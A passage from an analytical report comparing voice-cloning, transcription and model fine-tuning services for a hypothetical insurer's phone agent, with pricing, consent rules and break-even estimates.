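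Cartesia's voice clones are simpler to buy. *Introducing Professional Voice Cloning*, by Yang, describes clones that Cartesia makes by fine-tuning Sonic, its text-to-speech model. Customers can order clones in 15 languages through the website or the API, without talking to a salesperson. Training is free, and a trained voice costs the same to use as an instant clone. Yang credits new infrastructure that makes training and running the clones much cheaper.

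At launch, the cheapest plan with this feature was Startup, at $49 a month. It included 1.25 million credits, and each character of text uses one. If speech runs at about 900 characters a minute, the credits cover roughly 23 hours. An agent that talks for half of a five-minute call would use up the credits in about 560 calls, so the insurer would soon need a larger plan. Yang's post is undated, so the current price may differ. For someone who only wants one trained voice, ElevenLabs' Creator plan costs less than half as much.

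Yang also writes that a Cartesia clone copies the "environment" of the recordings along with the speaker's tone and cadence. This helps with good studio recordings, but the insurer's customers will hear background noise if the recordings come from a busy call center.

### An actor's voice from one minute of speech

OpenAI's cloning needs far less audio than any of these. The sample can last at most 60 seconds, and OpenAI recommends at least ten for GPT-Live, its model for live spoken conversation. The model copies the sample's pace, energy, pauses and habits, so OpenAI advises customers to record exactly the voice they want and to try several samples. An organization can have up to 20 cloned voices.

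OpenAI's and Microsoft's consent rules suit the insurer that wants to use the voice of the actor from its advertisements. ElevenLabs requires the actor to make the clone in his own account. At OpenAI, he records a fixed sentence of consent, and the insurer uploads that recording with the voice sample. Microsoft also uses a recorded statement from the speaker. The voice then belongs to the insurer's project, so the actor can't disable it by letting a subscription lapse.

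The insurer still needs a contract with him, because the sentence he reads only permits OpenAI to make a synthetic version of his voice. It doesn't limit how the insurer uses that version.

A minute of audio may not be enough for an unusual accent. OpenAI supports custom voices with English accents in GPT-Live, but it tells developers to also name the accent, such as Irish English, in the instructions. That suggests the sample alone doesn't reliably determine the accent, which would fit what Kukanov and Chai found with Singaporean speakers. An insurer whose brand voice has a strong regional accent has more reason to pay for training.

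OpenAI can also create a voice from a written description, such as a calm adult with a mid-range pitch and an unhurried pace. This requires no recording or consent, and any API customer can use it. An organization can save up to 100 of these voices, which work only in GPT-Live. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that a voice is unique, so a competitor could get a similar one. The feature is therefore more useful to a small business that wants a pleasant voice than to a company that has spent years making one voice familiar.

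xAI, the maker of the Grok models, accepts a clip of up to 120 seconds and keeps the voice private to the customer's team. Only enterprise customers can create voices through the API; others use the website. xAI offers the feature only in the United States and excludes Illinois, probably because of the state's law on voiceprints. A national insurer would have to check whether it could use such a voice for callers in Illinois or only couldn't create one there.

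### Transcription

Mistral lets customers supply terms or a free-text description with the audio, but its account of Voxtral Transcribe 3 doesn't describe fine-tuning for customers. At $0.003 a minute for the smaller model, transcribing 100,000 five-minute calls would cost $1,500.

In Mistral's own tests on FLEURS, averaged over 45 languages, its larger model made fewer errors than ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 and about as many as Microsoft's current model. ElevenLabs had replaced Scribe v2 three weeks before Mistral published the results, so they don't show which company's model is more accurate now. They suggest that a buyer shouldn't choose a transcription supplier by its customization options alone, because a better general model with a term list may beat a worse one with custom training.

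Mistral's live version also predicts when the caller has finished speaking, using a small extra component on the same model. Callers reading long policy numbers to a claims department probably pause differently from callers booking a table, but neither Mistral nor ElevenLabs has announced that customers can train this component.

Besides lists, Microsoft has offered custom speech models, which an older Microsoft post describes as trained on top of a general speech-to-text model with a customer's data. Fine-tuning Scribe for one company would be similar, if ElevenLabs' plan includes it. The post predates the latest models, so a business that needs trained transcription would need to ask Microsoft for its current terms.

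### Models that take in speech and answer in speech

ElevenLabs' agents use a chain of models, but some competitors sell a single model that takes in the caller's speech and produces a spoken reply. Examples are GPT-Live, OpenAI's realtime models and Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic. A single model can use information that a transcript leaves out, such as the caller's tone. Amazon (2025) cited this as a strength of the first Nova Sonic.

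Customers can change less in these models. They can write instructions, connect tools and choose a voice, and at OpenAI and xAI they can add a custom voice. AWS supplies ready-made voices for Nova 2 Sonic, including some that can switch between languages.

There is no good evidence that customers can fine-tune any of the three. AWS's *Nova 2 Sonic* lists the model's supported and unsupported features, and fine-tuning is in neither list. AWS does describe fine-tuning options for Nova 2 Lite, but that is a language model. In its report on the first Nova Sonic, Amazon said the model handled real-world speech well without task-specific fine-tuning. This evidence suggests that Amazon doesn't offer fine-tuning for its speech models, but doesn't prove it.

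A user in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* wrote that OpenAI offered supervised fine-tuning only for versions of GPT-4.1 and reinforcement fine-tuning only for o4-mini. None of these is a speech model. One user's post is weak evidence, but it is consistent with OpenAI's other recent decisions.

If the insurer's agent keeps mishearing street names, a chain lets the insurer work on the transcription step separately. It can send Scribe a list of the names, train the transcription model, or build its own chain with another company's model in place of Scribe. A single model uses the same weights to recognize speech and to answer, so training it to recognize street names better might also change how it explains a refusal. Roh and colleagues found side effects of this kind in models that take speech as input.

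The closest offering is Tinker, which added audio support in July with Inkling, Thinking Machines Lab's own model. A company with the right engineers could use it to experiment with training a model on recorded speech, but this would be research, which most insurers should not want to do on their phone lines.

OpenAI is moving further toward single models. It will shut down three families of text-to-speech models on 6 January 2027 and recommends a realtime model as the replacement. Developers who only want text read aloud have to instruct that model not to add commentary. An insurer using it to read out legally binding terms would want to test how reliably that instruction works.

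### OpenAI stops selling fine-tuning

OpenAI, for years an obvious place to get a fine-tuned language model, is closing its fine-tuning service. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting training jobs from organizations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it also cut off organizations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers can't start new jobs after 6 January 2027.

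Models that customers have already trained keep working until OpenAI retires the base model. It will retire GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027, so a company that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the last possible day could use its model for about a week. OpenAI announced this retirement three months ahead, although its policy now promises at least six months' notice for generally available models. In some cases, a customer may be able to keep a model running longer by paying for dedicated capacity.

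Sawers (2026), writing for the software company Tessl, notes that OpenAI had recommended fine-tuning to businesses only a year earlier, comparing it to a tailored suit. He argues that OpenAI changed course because frontier models have become good enough to reduce the need for it. If he is right, ElevenLabs is entering the fine-tuning business just as OpenAI, one of the largest suppliers, is leaving it.

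Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) gives nearly the opposite account, that few companies trained their own models because the tools were bad and expensive, and that demand has grown as the tools have improved. The company sells these tools, so it has as much interest in this account as OpenAI has in selling its newest models.

Both can be partly right. The large savings at Keeta and Bridgewater came from using a trained open-weight model instead of a frontier one, and OpenAI has little reason to help customers do that. A company like ElevenLabs, which doesn't sell a frontier language model, loses nothing if its customers switch to a cheaper one. OpenAI's exit is therefore better evidence of its own interests than of whether fine-tuning works for a call center.

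The GPT-4.1 case also shows a risk of closed models, because the customer can't take the trained weights elsewhere and has to start again with prompts on a new model.

Unlike OpenAI, AWS has expanded fine-tuning of its closed models. It offers supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning for Nova 2 Lite, and lets customers take part in the earlier pre-training stage. AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025) describes a further service in which the customer's own software calculates the reward during reinforcement learning. The insurer could write a program that scores a reply zero if it promises a refund the rules don't allow, and run the program alongside its own policy database.

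This is already close to letting a business pick its own metric, but the insurer has to turn the metric into working code, and Nova Forge trains only Amazon's models. AWS also provides tools for adding safety rules and says the service reduces catastrophic forgetting, though its announcement contains no figures on forgetting.

### Training an open-weight model on rented machines

Tinker, the service from Thinking Machines Lab, divides the work between the customer and the supplier. The customer writes a program that decides what to train on and how to score it. Tinker runs the chips. The program controls them through four commands, which the insurer could use for the renewal calls like this:

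1. The program sends a logged call to the model and uses "sample" to get four possible replies.
2. The insurer's own code scores each reply, for example by checking whether the policy ended up renewed at the right address.
3. The program uses "forward_backward" to calculate how small changes in the weights would make the better replies more likely.
4. "Optim_step" changes the weights, and "save_state" stores the result so that the insurer can return to it.

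It repeats this over many calls. The quality of the training depends entirely on the insurer's code, especially the second step. Tinker will also train a model to make false promises if the scores favor them.

Thinking Machines Lab publishes ready-made training recipes that save work. One of them, self-distillation fine-tuning, uses expert examples to guide the model while it learns from its own replies, which is similar to Keeta's approach. On a test of tool use, a small Qwen model scored 42.9% before training, 63.2% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning and 70.6% with this recipe. The result comes from one small, rather old model, so the insurer would have to test whether the advantage holds for its own model.

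Tinker, made by Thinking Machines Lab, started in 2025 with 14 text models from two families. It has since added more than 20, including models from DeepSeek, Kimi and NVIDIA, and its models now range from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters. ElevenLabs has promised only "certain" models. Thinking Machines Lab promises that customers own all their content and that it never trains on it. ElevenLabs' standard terms are more complicated, with a default license and an opt-out. Ownership should cover the trained weights, but a careful buyer would confirm that it can download them in a usable form.

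Together AI sells two training services. With *Together Post-Training*, the customer writes the training program, as with Tinker, and can use supervised or reinforcement learning on Qwen, GLM or Kimi models. With the managed Fine-Tuning service, which needs less code, the customer supplies examples or pairs of better and worse answers, and Together runs the training. Together also rents out hardware for running the finished model and says the customer owns the resulting models.

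The managed version makes only the training easier, though it is attractive to a company with few engineers. A managed job on pairs of better and worse replies could fail as badly as Keeta's did without reporting an error, so the insurer would learn of the failure from its tests or its callers.

Companies that can't send their calls to an outside supplier can use Google's OpenRL, which provides similar commands on their own Kubernetes cluster, a group of computers that shares out work automatically. *Model fine-tuning on Kubernetes* (Anthony, 2026) reports that Google released OpenRL as a research preview in June and has since donated it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which looks after open-source software. A hospital could use OpenRL to keep patients' transcripts in its own building, but it would need people who can run such a cluster. Anthony quotes one of OpenRL's developers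 on how heavily reinforcement learning loads the machines.

Companies can also fine-tune speech-to-text models themselves. AWS's *Own Your Voice AI Stack* advertises a one-day workshop, run with NVIDIA, on fine-tuning NVIDIA's Nemotron speech recognition model for a company's vocabulary and accents. Participants spend 90 minutes putting the model on a server and two hours fine-tuning it and working on its speed. Heidi Health, which used this approach for Australian medical speech, presents its experience. The advertisement includes no error rates.

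AWS argues, correctly, that a company buying transcription through an API has to accept the provider's accuracy, delay and prices. AWS and NVIDIA also have a commercial interest in this argument, because they sell the servers and chips a company would use to run its own model. The workshop is for advanced and expert engineers, which suggests the level of skill this work requires. Two hours is enough to run a training job on prepared data, but collecting the insurer's calls, correcting their transcripts and deciding whether the new model is safe to use would take far longer.

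A rough calculation shows when running a model is cheaper than buying transcription:

break-even minutes = monthly cost of running the model / price per minute

If a server costs $1 an hour, or $730 a month, and handles all the insurer's calls, it becomes cheaper than Mistral's $0.003 a minute at about 243,000 minutes a month, or 49,000 five-minute calls. If the insurer also spends $8,000 a month on part of an engineer's time, the break-even point rises to 2.9 million minutes, or about 580,000 calls. Few companies have that many calls, so most should fine-tune their own transcription model only if it correctly transcribes important words that a vendor's model gets wrong.

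The same reasoning applies less strongly to language models, which cost more to use, so a small trained model can save more money. In both cases the company has to supply the engineers, the tests and a plan for server failures. In return it can inspect every version, keep an old one running and move to a different host without retraining.

### What one supplier could add

The insurer could build most of what ElevenLabs plans today, partly from ElevenLabs' own products. It could train an open-weight language model at Tinker or Together, rent a server to run it and connect it to ElevenAgents, which accepts customers' own models. A professional voice clone would read out the replies. Ownership of the language model's weights would be much clearer than under the November plan.

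A customer can't easily buy from one supplier that takes responsibility for the whole call. If callers give low ratings after refusals, the language model may be wording the refusals badly, or the voice may sound cheerful at the wrong moment. When the two models come from different suppliers, each supplier can blame the other. ElevenLabs could listen to the calls and, in principle, train the language model to write better directions for the voice and the voice to follow them better. The distinctive part of its plan is training both models against a business metric the customer chooses, which none of the services in the table does.

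Murphy doesn't say that ElevenLabs will train the two together, however. It might run two separate projects, one for each model. A trial with four groups of callers would show whether the combination matters. These satisfaction scores are invented:

| | Original language model | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| Original voice | 75% | 77% |
| Fine-tuned voice | 76% | 81% |

The language model alone adds two points and the voice alone adds one, so the score would be 78% if the gains simply added up. The last group scored 81%, and the extra three points come from combining the two. If it had scored 78%, the insurer could have bought the language model and the voice from different suppliers and got the same result.

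Such an effect would be hard to measure. With 800 ratings in each group, the 95% margin of error on those three extra points is about 6 points. Halving that would take 3,200 ratings per group, or 160,000 calls in total if 8% of callers leave a rating. Even a large customer might use the service for months without learning whether it needed to use a single supplier.

ElevenLabs' rivals have already released parts of a fine-tuning offering, which is the case against waiting. Microsoft and Cartesia train voices, AWS lets customers define the reward used in training, and Tinker has had paying customers for a year. Fin sells a phone agent with a trained model, though it doesn't train one for each customer. ElevenLabs has published no results from a customer whose language model it fine-tuned.

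Relying on a single supplier also makes it harder to leave. If the insurer assembles the parts itself, it can replace the voice when a better one comes out and keep the language model, but if ElevenLabs has trained both to suit each other, changing either may undo some of the gain.

These drawbacks may be acceptable to a company that already uses ElevenAgents and has no machine learning engineers, because it otherwise couldn't fine-tune a model. A company with a few good engineers has less reason to wait. It could start with one narrow decision, such as when to transfer a caller, and train a small model for it on rented machines. If it later moved the work to ElevenLabs, it could reuse the calls it had checked and the tests it had written, and compare ElevenLabs' results with its own.
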